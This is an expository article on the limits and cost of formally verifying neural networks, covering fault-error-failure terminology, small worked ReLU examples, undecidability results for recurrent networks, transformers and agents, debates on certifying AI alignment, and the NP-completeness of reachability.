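# Can verification and validation rule out errors in neural network systems, and what must runtime error handling supply?

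## Faults, errors and failures in a system that contains a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the general shape of the function, and a training procedure sets the weights from examples. People use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, translate text and assist in medical diagnosis, and engineers increasingly build them into cars and other machines that can injure people.

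Some of a neural network's outputs will be wrong, and engineers can respond in two ways. They can look for the causes before release, by mathematical proof or testing, and remove them, which is usually called verification and validation. They can also design the system so that a wrong output during operation does no harm, which is called runtime error handling. Both take their vocabulary from dependable computing, the field concerned with whether people can justifiably trust the service a computer delivers.

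### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the definitions that many methods of safety analysis use. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong internal state or intermediate output that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, or what an investigator judges to be the cause, such as a bug, a wrong weight, a gap in the training data, a memory bit flipped by radiation, or an input crafted by an attacker.

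Khlaaf (2023) warns in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the meanings of "fault", "error" and "failure" differ between standards. She uses the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, where an error can be a human action and a fault is the trace that an error leaves in the software, so the error comes before the fault. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the order is always fault, error, failure.

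In a hypothetical example, a car uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. The people who collected the training images included none of pedestrians behind large umbrellas, and this gap is the fault. Training on those images produces weights that respond poorly to such pedestrians, but the fault stays *dormant* for months because nobody with an umbrella steps in front of the car. When somebody does, the network's output omits that person. The car's internal picture of the road is then wrong, which is the error. The planning software uses this picture and does not slow the car. The failure occurs when the car does not brake in time, and the collision is its consequence.

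Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, divides the same path into more steps. A limitation in the training data leaves an insufficiency in the trained model, and a triggering condition in the input, here the umbrella, exposes it. The model then gives an erroneous output. If no later processing step compensates for that output, the system takes an unsafe action. Runtime handling can provide this compensation. If a second sensor or a plausibility check had restored the missed pedestrian, there would have been a fault and an error but no failure. An error can also disappear by luck, because the system never uses the wrong value or overwrites it first. If the network makes the error in one frame but not in the next, the car may never act on it.

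Whether a wrong output counts as an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the pedestrian detector alone, a missed pedestrian is a failure. For the car, it is an internal error, and for the planning software, it is an external fault. Proving that the car will not fail therefore does not require proving that its network never errs, and a faultless network is not enough to make the car safe.

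Dormant faults can survive extensive testing. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (De Florio and Blondia, 2008) gives the example of Ariane 5 flight 501 in 1996. The rocket reused software that engineers had tested thoroughly on Ariane 4, where it complied with the specification. Ariane 5's different flight conditions activated a design fault that had stayed dormant on the older rocket, causing a loss of about 370 million euros. A system's *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions in which its designers mean it to work (Khlaaf uses "operational design domain", a term from automated driving). Evidence collected about software within its operating domain does not cover its use outside that domain.

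*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) points out that a neural network can misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs, because somebody misconfigured the training or used an unrepresentative training set. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the main safety standard for car electronics, adds that the fault can also be in the network's topology or the learning algorithm. It argues that all such faults have the same visible effect, an incorrect output for some input, and that the existing recommendations on failure analysis apply because most ordinary software fails the same way. That seems right for anyone who watches only the outputs, but it helps less with finding the cause, since a wrong output from a network does not lead back to a faulty line of code.

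Hardware components break at random, at rates that engineers can measure. Khlaaf objects to applying methods based on these rates to software and machine learning, because software failures are systematic, meaning that they result from the design and recur until somebody changes it. A gap in a neural network's training data, for instance, affects every car that uses that network.

### The four means, and where verification and validation belong

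Avižienis and colleagues group the ways of making a system dependable into four categories. *Fault prevention* keeps faults out of the system; for the car, this could mean planning the image collection to include bad weather. *Fault removal* reduces the number and severity of the faults that get in anyway. *Fault tolerance* keeps the service acceptable despite faults by detecting errors and recovering from them. *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause trouble, and what the consequences will be.

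People use all four because they carry out each one imperfectly. Prevention lets some faults through, removal misses some and can introduce new ones, and tolerance mechanisms are themselves software that may contain faults. Ariane 5, which had a mechanism for abnormal situations, is also an example of this last problem. *An Introduction to Software Engineering and Fault Tolerance* (Pelliccione, Muccini and colleagues, 2010) attributes the loss to improper handling of an exception, the signal by which a program reports that something has gone wrong.

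Verification and validation both fall under fault removal. *Verification* is checking, by proof or by test, that a system meets a stated specification. If the check turns up a violation, engineers diagnose the fault behind it and correct it, and then they verify again, in case the correction did damage. With a network the repetition is hard to avoid, since retraining can shift any of the weights. *Validation* is checking that the system, and the specification itself, serve the intended use in the real environment. (Avižienis and colleagues use the word a little more narrowly, for checking the specification.)

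The Ariane 5 software failed even though it met its specification, because the specification was written for an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. Verifying the software against that specification could not have revealed the problem, however careful the engineers were.

For the pedestrian detector there is work to do before verification can even start. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to check, as Burton remarks. Somebody has to settle what characterises a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much of an obstruction the system must find one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable before the car does something unsafe. The result has the form of a contract:

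for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

M(i) is the system's output for input i, A is the set of assumptions about the operating domain, and G is the guarantee. Verification can at best establish this statement. Validation addresses whether A describes real roads and whether G is what a pedestrian needs.

### Three kinds of network

The difficulty of proving such a contract depends partly on the kind of network. A *feedforward* network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is max(0, z), where z is the sum, so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive one is unchanged. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*,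 describes the ReLU as a switch that is off or on. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to multiplying the inputs by constants and adding.

A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the current item. Albarghouthi explains that one can unroll this loop into n copies for a sentence of n words, which gives a network without loops. But each sentence length gives a different unrolled network, so a property that must hold for sentences of every length must hold for infinitely many networks.

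The *transformer* is the design used in current large language models. It works on sequences, and its attention layers combine information from many positions at once. Each position receives a weighted average of values from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. Feedforward layers then process the result at each position separately. A transformer language model produces text one piece at a time, adding each piece to its input before computing the next.

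### Two networks for the larger of two numbers

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a pair of feedforward networks small enough to check by hand. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, has three hidden ReLU neurons, and adds up their values with weights to give one output. The first network is:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)
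- output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

The difference h₂ − h₃ is always x₂, and h₁ adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does. So the output is exactly the larger of the two numbers, for every input. The second network has the same structure and other weights:

- h₁ = max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
- output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

Bollig notes that it is less clear what this network computes. On the inputs he tries, its output is close to the larger number but not equal to it. The network would therefore fail a requirement to return the exact maximum. A more lenient requirement is that the output be at least as large as both inputs, which would suit a system in which a slight overestimate is harmless but an underestimate is not.

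| Inputs | Output of the second network | Larger input | At least as large as both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3.049 | 3 | yes |
| (4, 9) | 9.026 | 9 | yes |
| (4, 93) | 92.79 | 93 | no |

A tester who stopped after two tests would have passed this network. Multiplying out the weights shows why the third test goes differently. When neither number is negative and x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the third neuron is off and the output is

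0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07.

The factor on x₂ should be 1 but is slightly too small. The constant 0.07 makes up for the shortfall while the inputs are small. With x₁ = 4, it stops being enough when x₂ is a little above 18, so a tester could try every whole number from 4 to 18 for x₂ and find nothing wrong. In terms of the chain, the weights contain a fault that stays dormant for small inputs and is activated by the input (4, 93). The value 92.79 is then an error in the larger system that uses the network, and it leads to a failure if that system acts on it and delivers the wrong service.

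The requirement itself is also weak. For the inputs −10 and −20, the second network should output −10 but outputs 10.061. This output passes because it is at least as large as both inputs, even though it is wrong by more than 20. If negative numbers can occur in the intended use, verification against this requirement will not expose the problem. Validation might, because it includes considering what the output will be used for.

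Finding the larger of two numbers does not require a neural network, and Bollig says it is not a typical task for machine learning. The example is useful because we can state the correct answer for every input, which we cannot do for recognising a pedestrian. The network is also so small that a few lines of algebra were enough to find the fault. But networks in use can have millions of weights, and Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding what arbitrary programs compute. Can proof and testing still exclude errors like the one at (4, 93) from a system that contains a neural network? If not, what must happen at runtime to stop such an error from becoming a failure?

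## Undecidability, and which neural networks it reaches

Rice's theorem is about computer programs in general. Its proof builds on the halting problem, and whether the theorem applies to a particular kind of neural network depends on how that proof works.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem*, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later or run forever.

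No algorithm solves the problem. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H returns "stops" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H cannot exist. A class of yes/no questions is *undecidable* if, as here, no single algorithm answers every case correctly.

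In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. His theorem concerns *partial computable functions*, which are the functions that programs compute, including programs that never produce an output on some inputs. Let P be any set of these functions, such as the safe ones. If P contains some but not all of them, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes is in P. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to the safety of advanced AI.

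The proof turns a safety checker into a solution of the halting problem. Say that a program which never answers anything counts as safe, and let B be some unsafe program. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, we write a new program that takes any input x, first runs M on w, discards the result, and then does whatever B does with x. If M runs forever, the new program never answers, so it is safe. If M stops, the new program behaves exactly like B, so it is unsafe. A checker that judged the new program correctly would therefore tell us whether M stops, and no algorithm can do that in every case. (If a program that never answers counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in the place of B.)

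The theorem covers only questions about what a program does. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a question about the program's text, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, can be decidable. The proof also needs a programming language in which one program can run any other for as long as that takes, and many neural networks cannot run other programs in this way.

### What the theorems leave open

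Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but people regularly prove things about particular programs. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, produced a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. Xavier Leroy and colleagues produced a similar proof for CompCert, a C compiler, showing that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. Both teams wrote their software to make a proof feasible. The seL4 developers used a restricted part of the C language, and Leroy's team wrote most of CompCert in a language that accepts only functions that always terminate.

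Automatic tools can also give up on some cases. A *sound verifier* never declares a property proved when it is false, and a *complete verifier* proves the property whenever it is true. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier that always finishes can be both for arbitrary programs, but a sound verifier may return "don't know". Similarly, a type checker rejects a program that adds a number to a word, even if the offending line can never run, but no program it accepts will make that mistake.

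Undecidability also applies only to infinite classes of questions, never to a single fixed question. Whether a given pedestrian detector satisfies a given contract has a yes-or-no answer, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. This doesn't help us find out which one is correct, but it shows that the theorem leaves the single case open. The questions in an infinite class can all be about the same system, however. An interpreter is one fixed program that runs any program supplied to it, so the question "will the interpreter stop on this input?" is undecidable when the input varies.

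For a single system, the corresponding limit comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Let F be a consistent proof system that includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers and whose proofs a program can list. Some statements are neither provable nor refutable in F, and F cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a program lists F's proofs one after another and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Because F is consistent, the program runs forever, but F cannot prove this, since such a proof would establish F's consistency. A stronger proof system can prove it, but the same construction gives another program that runs forever without the stronger system being able to prove it.

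Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier working in one such formal system will fail to prove some safe systems safe. This is true of a verifier that must handle every possible program. But the program in the example exists only to encode a question about logic, and Gödel's theorem does not show that a braking controller is in the same position. If engineers fail to prove a true property of their controller, the theorem is little reason to think that no proof exists.

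### Feedforward networks with ReLU neurons

The construction in Rice's proof fails for a feedforward network, which performs the same number of operations on every input and so cannot first run another program for as long as necessary. ReLU networks also compute only a small part of all partial computable functions, because each function they compute consists of finitely many linear pieces.

That Rice's theorem does not apply is no proof that verification is possible. Bollig supplies the positive argument by translating the network into *linear real arithmetic*. This is a language for statements about real numbers in which one may add, multiply a variable by a fixed number, compare two quantities, and use "not", "or" and "there is". A ReLU neuron y = max(0, z) fits into it as

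(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Together, the statements for all neurons describe the whole network, and the contract can be written as another statement in the same language. An algorithm can decide every sentence of linear real arithmetic, so it can decide whether the network satisfies the contract. Bollig proves this by writing real numbers as infinite strings of digits and building, for each formula, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the strings for which the formula is true. It is then easy to check from the machine's diagram whether it accepts any string.

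He also expresses several useful requirements in this language: small changes to an image leave its classification unchanged, a lending decision ignores sensitive features such as gender, and a small network gives the same classifications as the large one it replaces. Many requirements reduce to the *reachability problem*, which is to decide whether a given network maps any input in one set to an output in another. A contract fails exactly when an input that meets the assumptions produces an output that violates the guarantee.

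The network that approximates the larger of two numbers is small enough to decide by hand. Let the operating domain be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 9, and let the guarantee be that the output is at least as large as both inputs. In this domain the first neuron is never off when it matters, and the other two divide the square into three regions. In each, the output minus the larger input is a linear expression:

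| Region | Output minus the larger input | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ | 0.0016, at (9, 9) |
| x₁ > x₂, second neuron on | 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ | just above 0.0016, near (9, 9) |
| x₁ > x₂, second neuron off | 0.07 + 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ | about 0.017 |

A linear expression takes its smallest value at a corner of its region, so checking the corners is enough. None of the corner values is negative, so the contract holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. If the domain goes up to 10 instead of 9, the same check finds a counterexample at (10, 10), where the output is 9.994. This point is much closer to the harmless inputs than (4, 93), the failing test from the previous section.

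Alfred Tarski showed that statements about real numbers are decidable even when they include products of variables, whereas the same statements about whole numbers are undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita explains that the language of real addition and multiplication is too weak to define the whole numbers, which are needed to encode programs as numbers and make statements about them. Gödel's gap between truth and provability therefore does not arise for ReLU networks with contracts in linear real arithmetic. Every such contract that is true has a proof, although finding it can take exponentially long.

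### Sigmoid and tanh

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead. The sigmoid, σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and tanh is a similar curve from −1 to 1. Both contain the exponential function, which linear real arithmetic cannot express. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable with the exponential function added, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

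Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that verification is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations, where NLReLU(z) = ln(1 + max(0, z)). In one direction of the proof, a sigmoid neuron y = σ(z) is rewritten as the equation y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem could also verify these networks.

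The other direction requires building the exponential function out of activation functions. Bollig spells out the steps. For r ≥ 1, NLReLU(r − 1) is the natural logarithm of r. For r between 0 and 1,

ln r = σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r),

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. A formula can use an inverse by exchanging the roles of a neuron's input and output. Exchanging them for the logarithm gives the exponential function, and multiplication follows because r · s = e^(ln r + ln s) for positive numbers. Any instance of Tarski's problem thus becomes a question about networks.

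This construction uses the sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU together, so the equivalence does not follow for networks with only sigmoid neurons. Their verification could turn out to be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), which presents a tool for checking machines with neural controllers, shows that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is unproved and concerns the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. If true, it would also settle Tarski's problem.

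Ivanov and colleagues proved decidability for networks with one hidden layer without the conjecture, under assumptions they call mild. One is that e raised to each bias is rational, and the limits of the input ranges must meet a similar condition. But computers store biases as rational numbers, and e raised to any rational number other than 0 is irrational. A network as stored on a computer therefore almost never meets these assumptions, though one can change its biases by tiny amounts until they satisfy the condition.

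Allowing a tolerance removes most of the practical difficulty. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the problem becomes decidable if one relaxes every constraint by a small fixed amount δ. The difficulty arises when the output exactly touches the permitted limit. An algorithm can compute an exponential to any number of digits, but if two quantities agree in the first million digits, it may still be unable to determine whether they are equal. Exact equality doesn't matter to an engineer who can accept an output 0.001 past the limit.

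### Networks that run in a loop

The situation changes when a network can run for an unlimited number of steps. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A network has no tape, so the value of a neuron has to encode the tape's entire contents.

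To let a ReLU network read a tape of zeros and ones, one can write the tape as a base-4 number that uses only the digits 1 and 3, where 1 stands for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) explain in *Iterated Narrow Networks* why binary digits don't work. In binary, the tapes 0111… and 1000… become the same number, just as 0.999… equals 1. Reading the first binary digit also requires a jump at one half, and a ReLU network computes only continuous functions.

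The tape 1, 0, 1 then becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. A tape that begins with 0 always gives a number between 1/4 and 1/2, and a tape that begins with 1 gives a number between 3/4 and 1. Because of the gap between these ranges, two ReLU neurons can read the first symbol b of the tape x:

b = max(0, 4x − 2) − max(0, 4x − 3).

For x = 0.859375 this is 1.4375 − 0.4375 = 1, which is the correct first symbol. Computing 4x − 2b − 1 removes that symbol and leaves 0.4375, which encodes the remaining tape 0, 1. Computing (x + 2c + 1)/4 puts a new symbol c in front. If one number encodes the tape to the left of the head and another encodes the tape to the right, moving the head means taking the first symbol from one number and putting it at the front of the other.

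Such a network can run any other program for as long as that takes, which is what Rice's proof requires. Whether the network will ever reach a given state is therefore undecidable, because answering that question would solve the halting problem. The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision, since each symbol on the tape takes up two bits and a 64-bit number can hold at most 32 symbols.

For every Turing machine, Bournez and colleagues construct a ReLU network that simulates it, with at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The network turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. If the number of rounds is unlimited, the reachability problem is undecidable even for networks this narrow.

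Part of the difficulty was that verifiers check whole regions of starting points, such as all values between 0.2 and 0.3, and almost every point in such a region encodes no tape. If one of these meaningless points could reach the target region, the answer would no longer show whether the Turing machine halts. The construction prevents this with its fourth number, which starts at zero, then rises above zero and stays there as soon as the simulation reads a digit other than 1 or 3. A target region that requires this number to be zero therefore excludes the meaningless points.

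Reachability can be undecidable even for a single network. Bournez and colleagues can build their network from a universal Turing machine, which works like the interpreter described earlier. The infinite class then consists of different starting points for that network, and no algorithm can answer every reachability question about the network.

If the number of rounds has a limit, one can unroll the loop into a feedforward ReLU network, whose verification is decidable. For a neural controller that steers a car, whether the car will ever leave its lane may therefore be undecidable in general, but whether it will leave its lane within the next thousand steps is decidable if linear formulas also describe how the car moves. Bournez and colleagues state that their simulation requires exact encodings and that they claim nothing similar for starting points close to an encoding. A controller that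 works with noisy sensor readings is unlikely to carry out a hidden computation of this kind by accident, but a general verifier would have to allow for it.

Undecidability can also arise when the network always stops. Bollig considers recurrent networks that classify strings of symbols, as a spam filter does, and take exactly one step per symbol. It is undecidable whether such a network classifies at least one string as positive. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move at random between finitely many states and for which the corresponding question is undecidable. The network's hidden state tracks the probability that the automaton is in each of its states. The infinite class here is the set of possible strings.

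### Transformers, and agents with external memory

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked the same question about transformer encoders, which read a whole text and either accept or reject it. They asked whether there is any text that a given encoder accepts. Many verification tasks take this form. For example, to prove that an encoder accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a permitted value, one checks whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule.

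The problem is undecidable for a class of encoders that theorists often study. In this class, the numbers that mark positions in the text grow without limit, attention goes entirely to the positions with the highest score, and a small ReLU network helps to compute the scores. The proof turns an undecidable puzzle about fitting tiles together into a question about what such an encoder accepts. The proof still works if the encoder's precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is about enough to give each position its own number.

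Either of two restrictions makes the problem decidable. The first is a maximum text length, which leaves only finitely many texts, so an algorithm can try them all. The second is *fixed-width arithmetic*, in which every number has the same limited number of bits, b. There are then only 2ᵇ different numbers, so the position markers must eventually repeat and attention can no longer distinguish all positions. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is then decidable, but deciding it takes a lot of computing time.

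The undecidability result describes idealised transformers. Language models in use differ from these because they run on fixed-width numbers, have a maximum input length, and use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer and colleagues also note that their theorem does not exclude incomplete methods, and the transformer verification tools they survey were already incomplete.

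A language model that generates text step by step can do more than an encoder, because it can use the text it has written as scratch paper. Sälzer and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Pérez and colleagues that transformers with a decoder, the part that generates output, can simulate any Turing machine, and conclude that almost all verification questions about this idealised design are undecidable. A real model, however, can use only a limited window of text at a time. Suppose the window holds at most n pieces of text from a vocabulary of V pieces, and the model always chooses the most probable continuation. There are at most Vⁿ different full windows, and once one recurs, the model will repeat itself forever. An algorithm could in principle follow the model until it stops or repeats.

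This argument fails when the model has external memory. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a file system or a program interpreter, to act over many steps. The files can serve as the tape and the model as the rule table. If the model follows a small set of rules without mistakes and the memory can grow without limit, together they can carry out any computation. Fixed-width arithmetic inside the model does not prevent this, because the storage is outside the model.

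More directly, an agent that writes and runs ordinary programs also brings in all the undecidable questions about those programs. No algorithm can tell, for every script an agent might write, whether the script will ever delete a certain file. But an operating system can refuse every request to delete the file, and proving that the file is safe then means examining the part of the operating system that refuses those requests, not the scripts.

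In each undecidable case, some quantity has no upper limit:

| System | Without limit in the undecidable case | A limit that restores decidability |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent ReLU network that classifies strings | Length of the string, precision of the hidden state | A maximum length, or fixed-width numbers |
| ReLU network that receives its own output | Number of rounds, precision | A maximum number of rounds, or fixed-width numbers |
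| Transformer encoder that attends only to the highest scores | Length of the text, and with it the precision | A maximum length, or fixed-width numbers |
| Language model with external memory | Size of the memory | A fixed memory size |

### The dispute about finite machines

Every machine that anyone can build has limited memory. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that the obstacles from Rice's and Gödel's theorems disappear if developers restrict advanced AI to finite systems that are guaranteed to halt, because one could in principle check such a system exhaustively.

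The guarantee to halt is the weaker part of this proposal. For any program M, one can write a second program that, given an input n, runs M for n steps and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The second program halts on every input, but whether it ever outputs 1 depends on whether M ever stops, so the question is as undecidable as the halting problem. Bollig's recurrent networks illustrate the same point, since they too always halt. Exhaustive checking is possible because there are only finitely many inputs and internal states. With finite memory, even the guarantee to halt is unnecessary, because a deterministic machine that runs long enough without outside input must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same states forever.

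Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns finite structures, meaning finite collections of objects with relations between them, and sentences that describe such structures with expressions like "for all" and "there is". According to the theorem, no algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof again goes back to the halting problem. For a Turing machine M, one writes a sentence saying that:

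- the objects form a row of moments and tape positions;
- the tape holds the input at the first moment;
- each moment follows from the one before by M's rules;
- M has halted at some moment.

If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure that fits this description, and if M never halts, no finite structure fits it. An algorithm that could tell whether any finite structure fits a given sentence would therefore solve the halting problem.

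The theorem about all finite structures is relevant to a single deployed system only if that system can acquire more memory without any stated limit, for instance by renting servers. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certifying one fixed finite structure is decidable by exhaustive search, but argues that this is not enough for an AI that modifies itself, because the guarantee must hold for whatever configuration the system produces next. However, if the computer's memory is fixed, the program is part of what that memory contains, so every version it could become is already among the states of the same finite structure.

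Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all sentences. Some sentences have a simple proof that covers every size. For example, a programmer can prove by induction that a certain loop finds the largest number in a list of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita's second argument about self-modification does not depend on finiteness. He describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. He derives this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status, and the derivation appears sound. He concludes from this that one can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

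That conclusion is too strong. Let "safe" mean that a program gives an answer to every input. Let the successor of a program first compute the program's answer to the input 0. If that answer is 0, the successor loops forever. Otherwise it returns the program's answer to the actual input, plus one. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem because it turns the safe program that returns its input into one that never answers, and the successor of a program that never answers also never answers. If we start with the program that always answers 1, its successor always answers 2, the next one always answers 3, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, but a short induction proves that every program in the series is safe.

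The theorem excludes only a method that works for every starting program. A system could, for example, require every modification to come with a proof that the new version is safe. It would sometimes reject harmless improvements because nobody had found a proof, much as a type checker rejects some harmless programs. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses such proof-carrying code and considers the loss of generality a sacrifice. That sacrifice may be acceptable for a safety-critical system.

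*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) draws the line between architectures in much the same place. Großmann (2026) reports its main results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. For architectures that can simulate any Turing machine, it is undecidable whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property for all inputs. For feedforward networks, deciding this is NP-hard, which is a statement about computing time. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify such a property when the set of possible inputs is unbounded. Großmann argues that alignment is not a solvable problem, but adds that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

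Undecidability therefore does not prevent a proof about a deployed system with a fixed memory. Exhaustive search can decide such a system's properties in principle, but even a machine with a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and no computer will ever go through them one by one.

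## The cost of verification where it is possible

Checking a computer's memory states one by one is impractical, but a verifier can check infinitely many inputs to a ReLU network at once, because the output is a linear expression once we fix which neurons are on. Verification can still take a long time because a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

### One linear program for each pattern

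With the pattern fixed, the reachability problem becomes a *linear program*, which means finding the smallest or largest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities. Algorithms solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube.

The network that approximates the larger of two numbers has three hidden neurons and therefore eight patterns. If both inputs lie between 0 and 9, five of the eight can occur only at the point (0, 0). Everywhere else the first neuron is on, which eliminates four patterns. The second neuron is off only if x₂ is less than about a tenth of x₁, and the third is off only if x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so the two are never off together. That leaves the three regions found earlier. Where x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the output minus x₂ is

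0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂.

Both factors are negative, so the expression is smallest where both inputs are largest. With x₁ = x₂ = x it becomes 0.07 − 0.0076x, which reaches zero at about 9.21. The network therefore meets the requirement "at least as large as both inputs" on every square whose sides run from 0 to at most that value, so it meets it on the square up to 9 but not on the one up to 10.

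Eight patterns are easy to check, but ACAS Xu, an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers often use as a test case, has networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network can therefore have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Why reachability is NP-complete

Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can find the right pattern quickly for every network. *NP* is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

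Guy Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found mistakes in both halves of the proof.

One half of an NP-completeness proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input as the short proof, since one can run the network on it and check the output. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument did not rule out that every suitable input has so many digits that writing it down takes exponential time. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the neurons, which takes one bit per neuron. A linear program then checks whether any input fits the pattern and leads to the output in question. The extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also derives the missing limit on the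 digits. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so a network that has a counterexample also has one of polynomial length.

The other half has to show that the problem is NP-hard, and it does so by turning a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all clauses. Sälzer and Lange build a network with a single hidden layer and one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true:

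- For each variable x, two neurons compute max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½). Their sum is ½ if x is exactly 0 or 1 and less than ½ in between.
- For each clause, one neuron computes max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up the three entries and "not x" counts as 1 − x. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 0 for a satisfied clause and 1 for an unsatisfied one.
- The output is the sum of all variable neurons minus the sum of all clause neurons.

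With n variables, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. An algorithm that decides whether the network can output n/2 therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution.

The variable neurons are needed because inputs can lie between 0 and 1. For example, the formula "X or X or X" and "not X or not X or not X" is contradictory, but at x = ½ both sums are 1.5, so both clause neurons are 0, as if the formula had a solution. Katz and colleagues included a component meant to admit only values close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it admits every value from 0 to 1. Katz and colleagues fixed this in a later version of their paper, but did not fix the gap about the digits.

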